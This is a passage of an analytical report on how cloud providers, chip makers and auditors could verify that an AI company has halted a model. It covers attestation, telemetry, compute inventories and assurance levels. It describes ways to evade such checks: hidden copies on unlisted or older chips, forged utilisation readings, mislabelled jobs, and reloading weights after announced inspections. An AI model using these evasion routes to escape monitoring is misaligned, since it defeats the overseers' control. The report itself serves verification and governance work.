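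Confidential computing goes further by having the hardware encrypt a customer's data and code while they are in use, so the machine's operator can copy what is in memory but can't read it. AI companies have good reason to want this, because the owner of a model's weights does not want to expose them to whoever runs the machine. The machine needs full access to the weights, the request and the answer to run the model, as Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference. The protection causes a fairly small slowdown. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the version built into ordinary processors reduced throughput by less than 10 per cent and increased response time by less than 20 per cent on Meta's Llama 2 models.

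When a customer uses confidential computing, the provider still knows how many accelerators the customer has and for how long, how much power they draw, and how much data goes in and out. But it loses any prospect of identifying the weights. The better security against theft that Heim and colleagues want providers to supply therefore makes it harder for providers to act as verifiers.

They hope that the same technology will eventually let customers prove things about their work without revealing the rest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes one version, in which Nvidia's hardware gives users evidence that they are getting answers from the advertised model. Users then have to trust the chip maker instead of the company selling the service. If every machine on a list could prove that it was running something other than the halted model, the claim about listed machines would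 be much stronger, but the cloud provider would contribute little to that proof beyond the list.

### What Microsoft could find out about a customer

Microsoft faced a similar problem in 2025, though it concerned storage and AI services rather than a halted model. In May, after complaints from employees and press reports about the war in Gaza, the company announced that an internal review and fact-finding by an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. The inquiries included interviews with dozens of employees and an assessment of documents. Microsoft (2025) added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or see the ministry's government cloud, which other providers supported.

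On 6 August the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store files of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* identifies the unit as Unit 8200, which gathers signals intelligence. Microsoft opened a formal review on 15 August with the law firm Covington & Burling and a technical consultancy.

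Six weeks later the company's president told employees that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including storage and AI services. According to Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company reviewed its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and never opened the customer's content. The records contained evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith said the newspaper's sources had information that the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

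Microsoft could establish that an account had used certain services in a certain place, but its own rules kept it from checking what the stored files contained. In a halt, a provider would be in much the same position. It would have good records of the accelerators but would not be able to see the weights, partly because what it may investigate depends on its agreement with the customer.

The sequence of reviews is more worrying for a relying party. Microsoft's earlier review found nothing wrong, but within five months the company had evidence supporting parts of an outside allegation. A provider's statement that it has found no sign of a halted model running would deserve similar caution, especially if nobody had told it where to look. By contrast, once Microsoft had disabled the subscriptions, it could be certain that they were off, though not that the unit had stopped the work, which might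 have continued with another provider.

### The provider's own interests

The largest cloud providers have also invested in the companies they would be checking. Microsoft put its holding in OpenAI at about 27 per cent in October 2025. Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic, according to court filings from early 2025, and Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by November 2024. Later funding rounds have probably changed these figures. If the halt is real, a provider with such a stake earns less from renting out machines, and its stake may also fall in value.

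All three also sell models of their own. Anthropic offers Claude through Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry as well as AWS, so Google hosts a direct competitor to its Gemini models. If Anthropic halted a model, some of its customers would probably move to Gemini. Google would then have a commercial reason to want the halt strictly kept, or even to report a breach on thin evidence. As an investor in Anthropic, it would also have a reason to overlook a breach. It is hard to predict which motive would prevail. Either way, OpenAI would have grounds to distrust Google's certificate, because Google competes with OpenAI and owns part of Anthropic, another rival.

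The usual reply is that a provider caught issuing a false certificate for one customer could lose many others, since thousands of companies trust it with their data. The Microsoft case gives this some support because the company cut off services to a government customer and published the fact, although it acted after a newspaper had made the allegation public.

The fear of losing customers deters a provider from lying only to the extent that the lie is likely to be exposed. If the chance of exposure were 5 per cent, the damage would have to be more than twenty times the gain for the expected loss to exceed it. Outsiders would have difficulty finding a few hidden copies of a model on a cluster with thousands of chips. A provider could also mislead without lying, by certifying a halt only on its marketplace while the model still runs on machines it rents out. Its reputation also depends on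 discretion, so a provider that wants to protect its reputation may prefer to look less closely. Smith defended the decision not to open customer content partly by arguing that trust in Microsoft's privacy has business value.

A relying party could manage some of these problems by giving more weight to a provider with no stake in the halting company and no competing model, as is true of some smaller clouds, or by asking for the underlying records instead of only a conclusion. It could also treat a certificate as stronger evidence when the certificate goes against the provider's interests, for example when a provider reports that a company it has invested in has broken a halt.

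When a company runs its AI on its own machines, there is no outside cloud provider to certify a halt. Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, all run much of their AI on hardware they control. Heim and colleagues would count such companies as compute providers and give them the same duties, so that they couldn't avoid the rules by calling the use internal. That may produce better records, but if Google certified a halt of Gemini, it would still be vouching for itself.

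An agreement that relied on cloud providers would therefore be lopsided. Anthropic could offer statements from Amazon, Google and Microsoft about the machines they run or rent to it, but Google could offer nothing equivalent about Gemini. Google would also be one of the firms supplying the evidence about Anthropic.

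## What a chip maker can see and certify

A chip maker sells to many cloud providers and to competing AI companies, so its records can cover machines across many data centres, while a cloud provider can count only the machines in its own. Nvidia, the largest seller of accelerators, knows how many it has shipped and can tell a genuine one from a fake. It knows much less about who is using them and almost nothing about which model they are running.

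Nvidia doesn't handle users' requests, so it can't confirm that a public endpoint is off or that the last outside customer has gone. It could help with the claims about machines by checking that the machines on an agreed list exist and helping to estimate how many the list leaves out.

### Sales, repairs and downloads

A chip maker's sales records show how many chips it shipped, of what type, when and to whom. No one can be hiding more of its accelerators than the total it shipped. But the buyer is often not the company that runs the models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the supply chain was "very complicated", according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for data centres and clouds. If an AI company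 rents 10,000 GPUs from a cloud, Nvidia's invoice may name only the manufacturer.

Repair records can fill part of this gap. When a data centre returns a faulty chip under warranty, the maker learns who had that serial number on that date. Some chips in a large cluster fail every month, so regular returns from a site missing from the company's compute inventory would be a good reason to ask about that site. But a company hiding a cluster could throw its faulty chips away, and if it ran only one copy of a halted model on eight chips, none might fail during the halt.

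Download records for drivers, the software that lets a computer use the chip, are weaker evidence. A download suggests that somebody has a chip. But an owner can download a driver once, copy it to every machine and keep using it for years, so a lack of downloads doesn't show that nobody has one.

### What a signed message from a chip proves

In device attestation, a chip signs a message that proves its identity and the state of its firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it. Nvidia describes how this works on its recent GPUs in a post introducing its monitoring service. Software on the server requests measurements of the firmware and settings from the GPU, which signs them using a certificate on the chip that traces back to Nvidia. The server sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with reference values Nvidia produced when it built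 the firmware and returns a pass or fail.

To fake a passing attestation, a company would have to extract the signing key from a chip or break into Nvidia's systems. Each chip also has its own identity, so a company can't get the same hundred GPUs counted twice by showing them to an inspector in two buildings. Attestation is therefore good evidence that the listed machines are real and that nobody has tampered with their firmware.

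The check does not identify the model, because the weights are ordinary data that the server loads into the GPU's memory after the firmware has started. A GPU running the halted model would pass just as one running a permitted model would.

The signed evidence could identify the model only if it also covered the software that loads the weights. This software runs on the server's main processor, which may come from another maker, such as Intel or AMD. The processor would attest that it had started an approved loading program, and the program would compute the hash of each weights file before loading it. The verifier would need a list of permitted models rather than a list of halted ones, because further training would change a halted model's hash. This system might suit machines that serve a few finished products, but it would be a nuisance on research machines, where engineers load new weights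 all the time. A company that kept using a halted model itself would most likely do so on its research machines.

### Nvidia's monitoring service

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that would let data centre operators monitor all their GPUs from one dashboard. Nvidia said the service was optional and installed by the customer, and that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in 2026 and is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants.

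The customer installs a small software agent on each server. The agent sends readings of power, temperature, memory use, errors and how busy each GPU is to Nvidia's cloud service. Customers can see all their enrolled GPUs, even across several clouds, and run attestation daily or on demand. Nvidia says the agent can't change anything on the machine and collects only data about the machine's operation. It has published the agent's source code so customers can check this.

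This makes Fleet Intelligence fairly useful for a halt in which the company leaves its machines idle. The company could set an alert for any activity on them and have it sent to the verifier, along with the service's regular reports. A single report could cover machines in five clouds. The service is little help if the machines stay busy with other work, because its readings don't show which model is running.

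Job records would come closer to showing whether a halted model is still running, but Nvidia handles those in a separate product, Base Command, which TechSpot says schedules work and organises data. A company doesn't have to use Base Command, and even if it does, an engineer could give any name to a job that runs the halted model.

The readings are also easier to fake than the attestation. The GPU signs the measurements of its firmware, but the software that reports how busy the GPU is runs on a server the customer controls. A company under a halt could therefore forge the readings, and Nvidia would unknowingly pass them on.

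Few chips are enrolled so far. In a press release on 30 November 2026, Nvidia said the number was over 100,000, but it has sold millions and runs hundreds of thousands in its own cloud business. In the same release, it announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that providers in the region have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

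A service that Nvidia introduced as optional became a condition of doing business for some customers within a year. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American firm with customers in Malaysia, as saying that if promising to install the tool helped to get chips approved, "by all means, we're going to do it". A chip maker could probably impose the same condition to get machines enrolled before a halt. But the current requirement doesn't cover Amazon, Google, Microsoft or the American neoclouds, where an American company would probably run most copies of its model.

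### Location checks and the bills in Congress

Nvidia built the location feature to help find smuggled chips. PC Guide, citing Reuters, reports that the software estimates a GPU's location from the time its messages take to reach Nvidia's servers, and that this is about as accurate as guessing a location from an internet address.

The method works because a signal in optical fibre travels only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a signed reply arrives *t* milliseconds after a server sends its question, the chip is at most about 100*t* kilometres from that server, so a reply within 5 milliseconds puts it within 500 kilometres. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive early. A quick reply can therefore prove that the chip is near the server, while a slow one leaves its location uncertain.

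The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported chips. The Commerce Department could rely on inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

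The bill had not become law by early December. It was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, signalled support on the day of the hearing for a group of bills restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and that committee members want them in the defence bill too.

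The Chip Security Act would do little to verify a halt by an American company, even if it passes. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), applies to chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, so it would miss those that stay in the United States. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

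A chip can also be in the right place and still be running the halted model. Export controls have a similar problem with remote use. In an opening statement, Scott mentioned reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would pass a location check. The Commerce Department responded to remote use in November with separate rules, including a licence requirement for exports of advanced chips to those three countries as well as Indonesia and Brazil.

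Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be unannounced. An owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive. A company halting an AI service could prepare even more easily by clearing the model from memory shortly before the visit and reloading it afterwards, without moving any equipment.

### Smuggled, resold and older chips

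Nvidia's account of smuggling suggests that its records of chips in use are incomplete. Jensen Huang conceded to the Senate committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and he believed it had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He placed the problem further down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). When asked about companies that rent out computing power, he said that the end users were not his customers and that knowing who they were was a real problem.

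Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of its chips, are a useful test of how well a chip maker can inspect its customers. Nvidia tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed. Huang said that computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre sets them up, and that Nvidia came to think Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. By the time of the hearing, Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, but it was still investigating, and it had learned of some companies linked to Megaspeed only from recent press reports. The Justice Department was also investigating, and a department official told Mollman and Feldman that it had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

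Nvidia could inspect only as far as the customer allowed. When Megaspeed blocked its inspection, Nvidia could refuse to sell it more chips, but the chips already delivered could keep running. An AI company that needs new chips every year would take the threat of a no-sale list seriously, unless it expected to lose its supply anyway.

If every working chip had to report to its maker, a chip that stopped reporting might look suspicious. But a new chip could go months without reporting because nobody had plugged it in, and a verifier would have to open the boxes of new chips to find out.

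Smuggling would be a particular problem if a Chinese company announced a halt. Nvidia's records would not link smuggled chips to that company, and the company would have good reason to leave them off its inventory. Huang also told senators that some customers and countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence, and China is an obvious candidate because of its suspicion of American chips. For an American company, legal resale is probably a more common gap in the chip maker's records. A cloud provider that upgrades its machines can sell the old ones, and the chip maker may never learn who bought them.

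Older chips are harder to check. Fleet Intelligence can attest Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but it can only monitor the previous generation, Hopper, and it doesn't support the older A100. A company serving millions of customers would not want to depend on A100s, but a few dozen might be enough to run a secret copy for its own engineers, who could put up with slower answers.

### Accelerators from other makers

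An Nvidia certificate would not cover other makers' accelerators. AMD also sells them, and Anthropic runs Claude models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's GPUs. Engineers have to adapt the software to each kind of chip, but they can use the same trained model on all of them. Nvidia could truthfully certify that every GPU Anthropic rented was idle even if a Claude model that was supposed to be halted was still answering requests on TPUs.

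The verifier would need a statement from every maker whose chips the company could use. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators and run most of them in their own data centres, so no outside seller has a list of what they own. If Google halted a Gemini model, it would be vouching for itself as both chip maker and cloud provider. The factories that manufacture the chips could provide a partial check. TSMC in Taiwan makes accelerators for Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, and its production records could be used to estimate the maximum number of each that exist, but they would not show where the chips went next.

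Google is also starting to supply competitors. TechRadar's *Nvidia is reportedly reshuffling its cloud efforts to better combat growing competition* mentions that Meta might gain access to TPUs. Google would then have the same kind of records about Meta's hardware that Nvidia has about its customers' hardware. But Meta would have more reason to worry about giving Google evidence, because the two companies sell competing models.

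### Nvidia's interests

Nvidia sells more chips when the ones its customers already have are busy. Halting one model might hardly affect Nvidia's sales, since users would move to other models that probably also run on its chips, but a series of halts across the industry could reduce demand. Nvidia therefore has little reason to want halts to become common, though it is less clear that it would lie about one.

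In July 2026, Nvidia introduced a programme that gave it a more direct interest in keeping chips in use. It promised some cloud companies a minimum revenue and offered to lease GPUs they could not rent out. In return, it could take half of their revenue above a threshold, according to PYMNTS. If a halt cut $10 million from a cloud company's revenue above that threshold, Nvidia would lose $5 million. If the halt left many GPUs unrented, Nvidia might have to pay for them itself. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* puts Nvidia's commitments at $36 billion.

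In late August the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had paused some of these deals. Nvidia had told some cloud companies that they could rent the chips only to customers it approved, which irritated potential partners. It also preferred them to divide the capacity among several smaller AI firms instead of giving it to one large customer, according to The Next Web's (2026) account of the Journal's story. Some Nvidia employees worried about antitrust scrutiny and about how far the company could dictate its customers' business. Nvidia denied the pause and told Tom's Hardware that the model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand", but that statement did not address the reported restrictions on customers.

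If Nvidia approved the renters, it would have better records for checking a halt, because it would know who was using the chips as well as who had bought them. Huang's complaint that end users are not Nvidia's customers would no longer apply to those clouds. But Nvidia would also have a say over who gets scarce computing power, which would make it an awkward judge of whether one of the applicants had kept a promise to halt. A preference for smaller firms might also give it a reason to be strict with the largest ones.

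Personal ties are another risk. Huang acknowledged an affair with a senior Megaspeed executive, which he had not reported to Nvidia's board or the government. He denied giving her sensitive information about Nvidia. An auditor would normally have to disclose a close relationship with a senior person at the company it audits, but no such rule covers a chip maker that checks its own customers.

One reason to use Nvidia anyway is that nobody else can do some of the work. It holds the reference values for its firmware and issues the certificates used to verify its chips' identity, so any other verifier that used attestation would still depend on it. It also supplies most of the companies likely to be on either side of a halt. Late in 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia therefore has less reason to favour one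 over the other than Google, which has a stake in Anthropic and competing models of its own. These ties would not help if both companies wanted to keep serving their models in secret, because Nvidia would benefit from that too.

A relying party could reduce the risk by asking Nvidia only for facts that someone else can check, such as how many chips it shipped to each buyer and which serial numbers passed attestation on a given day. Buyers have their own copies of the shipping records, and an inspector can compare the serial numbers with the machines in the racks. Nvidia's opinion on whether a company had really stopped using a model would be much weaker evidence. A company wrongly accused of breaking a halt might also hesitate to challenge Nvidia in public, because it would need Nvidia's next generation of chips.

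## What an auditor can examine and conclude

An auditor can go inside the halting company, question its staff and read records that a cloud provider or chip maker never sees. But it has few records of its own and gets almost all its evidence from the company, so much of its work is comparing the company's records with one another and with evidence the company doesn't control, such as a supplier's invoices.

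No auditor appears to have published a check of a service halt, so anyone planning one would have to borrow from financial auditing and from proposals for checking AI companies' other claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed proposal for how outsiders could check safety and security at the leading AI companies.

### From the claim to the opinion

The auditor and the company first agree on the claim to be checked, including how it defines the model, the dates it covers and any exemptions. A narrow claim is easier to confirm, so both have a reason to prefer one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria and tests, and to widen the scope when something looks wrong. For a halt, the party relying on the audit should probably approve the claim's wording, because it has to decide what to do if the claim is true. The choice of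 tests is better left to the auditor, because a company that knew them in advance could prepare for them.

The auditor next checks the compute inventory. The company's engineers can supply a list, but its financial records are a better place to look for machines the list omits, because somebody usually has to pay for them. The auditor can search the company's payments for cloud providers, data-centre landlords and electricity suppliers that match no entry. It can also ask suppliers directly to confirm their dealings with the company. Payments won't reveal machines that a partner lends free of charge, so managers should state in writing that there are none.

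Auditors check a company's list of machines in two ways. They pick entries from the list and confirm that those machines exist, and they pick machines and check that the company listed them. In a halt, a missing entry does far more damage than a false one, so the auditor should put most of its effort into looking for unlisted machines.

The auditor then compares the inventory with the workload logs. In a 30-day halt, each accelerator has 720 hours to account for. If the company has *N* accelerators,

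unexplained hours = 720*N* − logged hours − idle hours

A company with 100,000 accelerators would have to account for 72 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. Running one copy of the model on eight accelerators all month would use 5,760 of those hours, or 0.008 per cent. Even if the company's logs accounted for 99.9 per cent of the hours, the rest would be enough to run twelve copies continuously.

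This calculation can't detect a job that the company logged under a false description, so the auditor also has to look inside some jobs. Random sampling is a poor way to find a small job. If each draw had a one-in-10,000 chance of landing on it, the auditor would need about 30,000 draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. A computer can search the whole log for the model's name and hash, but that finds only entries that the company labelled truthfully.

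Deployment records help narrow the search. They include the list of models approved for release, the rules that route requests to particular models, and the access log of the system that stores the weights. If the company keeps the weights in one well-guarded store and nobody accessed them during the halt, the auditor has good evidence that no new copy of the model started running. The evidence is much weaker if engineers could make their own copies of the weights before the halt.

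Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says that auditors primarily need access to people and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. In a halt, the most useful people to interview are probably the engineers who assign accelerators to teams and those who used the halted model every day. The auditor can ask the daily users what they switched to and compare their answers with the logs. It should interview each person separately, without managers present, and give everyone a private way to get in touch later. Brundage and colleagues also suggest bounties for whistleblowers who reveal unaccounted-for computing power.

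The auditor also tests the public endpoint, from accounts that the company can't link to the audit. The hard part is recognising the old model if the company offers it under a new name. Brundage and colleagues propose statistical signatures for a related purpose, confirming that customers are getting the same model the auditor examined. To check a halt, the auditor would record the model's answers to a large set of prompts beforehand and compare them with the answers of the company's other models afterwards. It should use the same sort of account both times. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that models answer slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be.

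At the data centres, the auditor compares serial numbers with the inventory and checks that machines listed as switched off really are off. It can pick some of the working machines at random and have an engineer show which weights each one has loaded. An announced visit gives the company time to prepare, so the auditor should also return without notice. Suppose that engineers secretly use the model on a fraction *q* of days, and that a visit on such a day finds it with probability *d*. The chance that *k* visits on random days find it at least once is

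1 − (1 − *qd*)ᵏ

If the engineers used the model on one day in ten and a visit on such a day always detected it, six visits would have a 47 per cent chance of catching them. The auditor would need 29 visits to reach 95 per cent. Continuous records are therefore more useful than visits, which serve mainly to check that the records have not been falsified.

The auditor's opinion should give the relying party enough detail to judge the evidence for itself. For example, it might state that no listed accelerator ran the model between 1 and 30 June, that 0.1 per cent of accelerator-hours remain unexplained, and that the auditor visited nine of fourteen sites, four of them without notice. It should also name anything the auditor did not examine, such as a laboratory run by a partner.

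Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse when an important one no longer holds. In a halt, a new cloud contract would be an obvious reason for a finding to lapse. They also want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, so an auditor kept out of one building without such justification would record the gap and count it against the company's claim.

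### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how far readers can rely on an audit. They designed the levels for audits of a company's safety and security during both development and deployment, not specifically for service halts. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust.

At AAL-1, a small team typically spends a few weeks testing one system through its API, with limited internal information. The team takes the company's statements largely at face value and can't detect deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues call this "limited assurance", but it differs from a limited assurance engagement under the international auditing standard. They concede that some other fields would not count an AAL-1 review as an audit.

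An AAL-2 audit takes months. The auditor interviews staff in several departments and sees samples of training and testing logs and records of how the company allocates its computing power. It relies mostly on evidence it has gathered itself. It can find sloppy practice and gaps between policy and behaviour in the areas it examines. But it assumes those areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving it, so it could miss a system the company had kept out of its records.

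AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors to work with the company for years. They have full access to the models, monitor deployments and computing use continuously, and may examine any system or decision. They would detect most concealment. Even so, Brundage and colleagues write that a very sceptical party, who expected the company to exploit any opportunity to deceive, would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

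AAL-4 is meant to withstand a well-resourced company that is trying hard to cheat. Several independently selected teams inspect sites at short notice and interview staff. They also use device attestation and tamper-evident logs, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" and suggest that it might one day be needed to verify cooperation between the United States and China. AAL-4 is the only level at which they expect auditors to find relatively small hidden inference jobs, such as a secretly running copy of a halted model.

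The table pairs each level with the strongest claim about a halt that it could plausibly support. The pairings are inferences from the general descriptions, and the costs and dates are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues from January 2026.

| Level | Claim it could support | Main gap | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The public endpoint is off | Private contracts and internal use | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
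| AAL-2 | The company serves no outside customer, if its records are honest | Deliberate concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | The model does not run on listed machines, apart from very small jobs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | The company runs the model nowhere | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

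The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon. In January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

A rival deciding whether to match a halt is close to the very sceptical party described earlier, and would want AAL-4 for the company-wide claim. How much a lower level would matter depends on why the rival cares about the halt. If it mainly fears losing customers, AAL-3 might be enough, because a company would struggle to hide service to thousands of customers from an AAL-3 auditor. If it fears that the model will speed up the company's research, even one hidden copy could matter a great deal.

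Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. At the rate Anthropic was earning in July 2026, $5 million was about forty minutes' revenue.

### Accounting for every job

An auditor can do little with workload logs that are incomplete or omit the model's name. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published a plan for more thorough records. Lifland made the general case for verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how companies could produce them.

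They aim to slow AI research by moving computing power from research to other uses, including serving customers. In their example of a company that has slowed down, the share of computing power used for customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. A service halt would, if anything, lower that share.

The company first builds a database that accounts for all its computing power. Each entry gives the type of accelerator, the hours used, the time window and the person or account responsible. Entries for inference also give the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange feeds into training. They include a transcript unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep one.

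The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. With a mixture of AI and human judgement, it sorts the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable, and it estimates how much hardware stood idle. Dean and Larsen give this example of the result:

| Use | Share of computing power |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
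| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the exchanges also feed into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Next, the company publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. It adds an account of the method, the discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, an estimated error rate and descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects from the "other research" category. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where misreporting is punished. They would begin with the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, a California law, and move to financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully. Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

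Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. A company could misdescribe its jobs or use computing power that the log doesn't cover, and employees could do either without the leadership's knowledge. Dean and Larsen estimate that further measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent even under significant pressure. In the version on the project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published the proposal relatively quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

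An error of 6 per cent might be tolerable in a slowdown. If a company promised to cut capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of its computing power and the true figure was 26, it would still have slowed down a great deal. In a halt, the promised figure is zero. If the error is a share of total computing power, it equals more than a quarter of what the example company uses to serve its customers.

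The database would be more useful for verifying a halt than the published breakdown. An auditor could search the inference entries for the halted model and add up the tokens. The total should be zero, apart from any exempt use. Because a halt covers every use of the model, the auditor would not have to decide which research counts as improving capabilities, the part that Dean and Larsen find hardest to define. But Dean and Larsen's entries for research jobs list the code and datasets but have no field for the model. A halting company would need to add one, since its own researchers are among the people most likely to want to use the model.

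The published shares would reveal very little if customers moved to another of the company's models, so the company would have to report a separate figure for the halted model.

### METR at Anthropic

METR, the non-profit evaluator that studied the Hugging Face breach, has more recently examined Anthropic from the inside. The work concerned risk and the pace of research, but it gives some idea of how much outsiders can establish with different amounts of access.

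*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers called their October review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication.

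METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An auditor who read only a company's own report on its halt would be in a weaker position. METR knew something about the models' abilities from other evidence, whereas a secret copy of a halted model might leave no trace outside the company.

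METR had much deeper access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

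In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), part of the same work, METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. This review and the October one covered different risks, so comparing them doesn't cleanly show how much access helps. Still, access to extensive internal data let METR question a specific finding.

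The study took eleven weeks, so an auditor starting from scratch would still be working well after a 30-day halt had ended. An auditor that already knew the company's systems could begin on the first day.

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that Anthropic give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that in Anthropic's own reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

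Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. In November, Amodei proposed that legislation on advanced AI should include embedded evaluators.

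Embedded evaluators could be especially useful for checking internal use. With the same tools as the engineers, they would notice if the halted model was still available to select, and they could ask the engineers what had replaced it. They would be much less likely to notice a copy that a few people kept to themselves.

Working so closely with the staff can make evaluators less independent. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators who go to staff drinks on Friday nights will find it difficult to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Amodei's comparison with banks also omits that bank supervisors act for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. A company halting its service could reduce the risk of capture by having a separate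 team, based outside its offices, sign the opinion using evidence from the embedded evaluators.

Rival companies have already accepted the same evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks of AI agents that the companies use internally. If two of them each halted a model at the same time, METR could in principle check both halts by the same method, so neither company could complain that the other had a more lenient auditor.

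### The White House accord and accreditation

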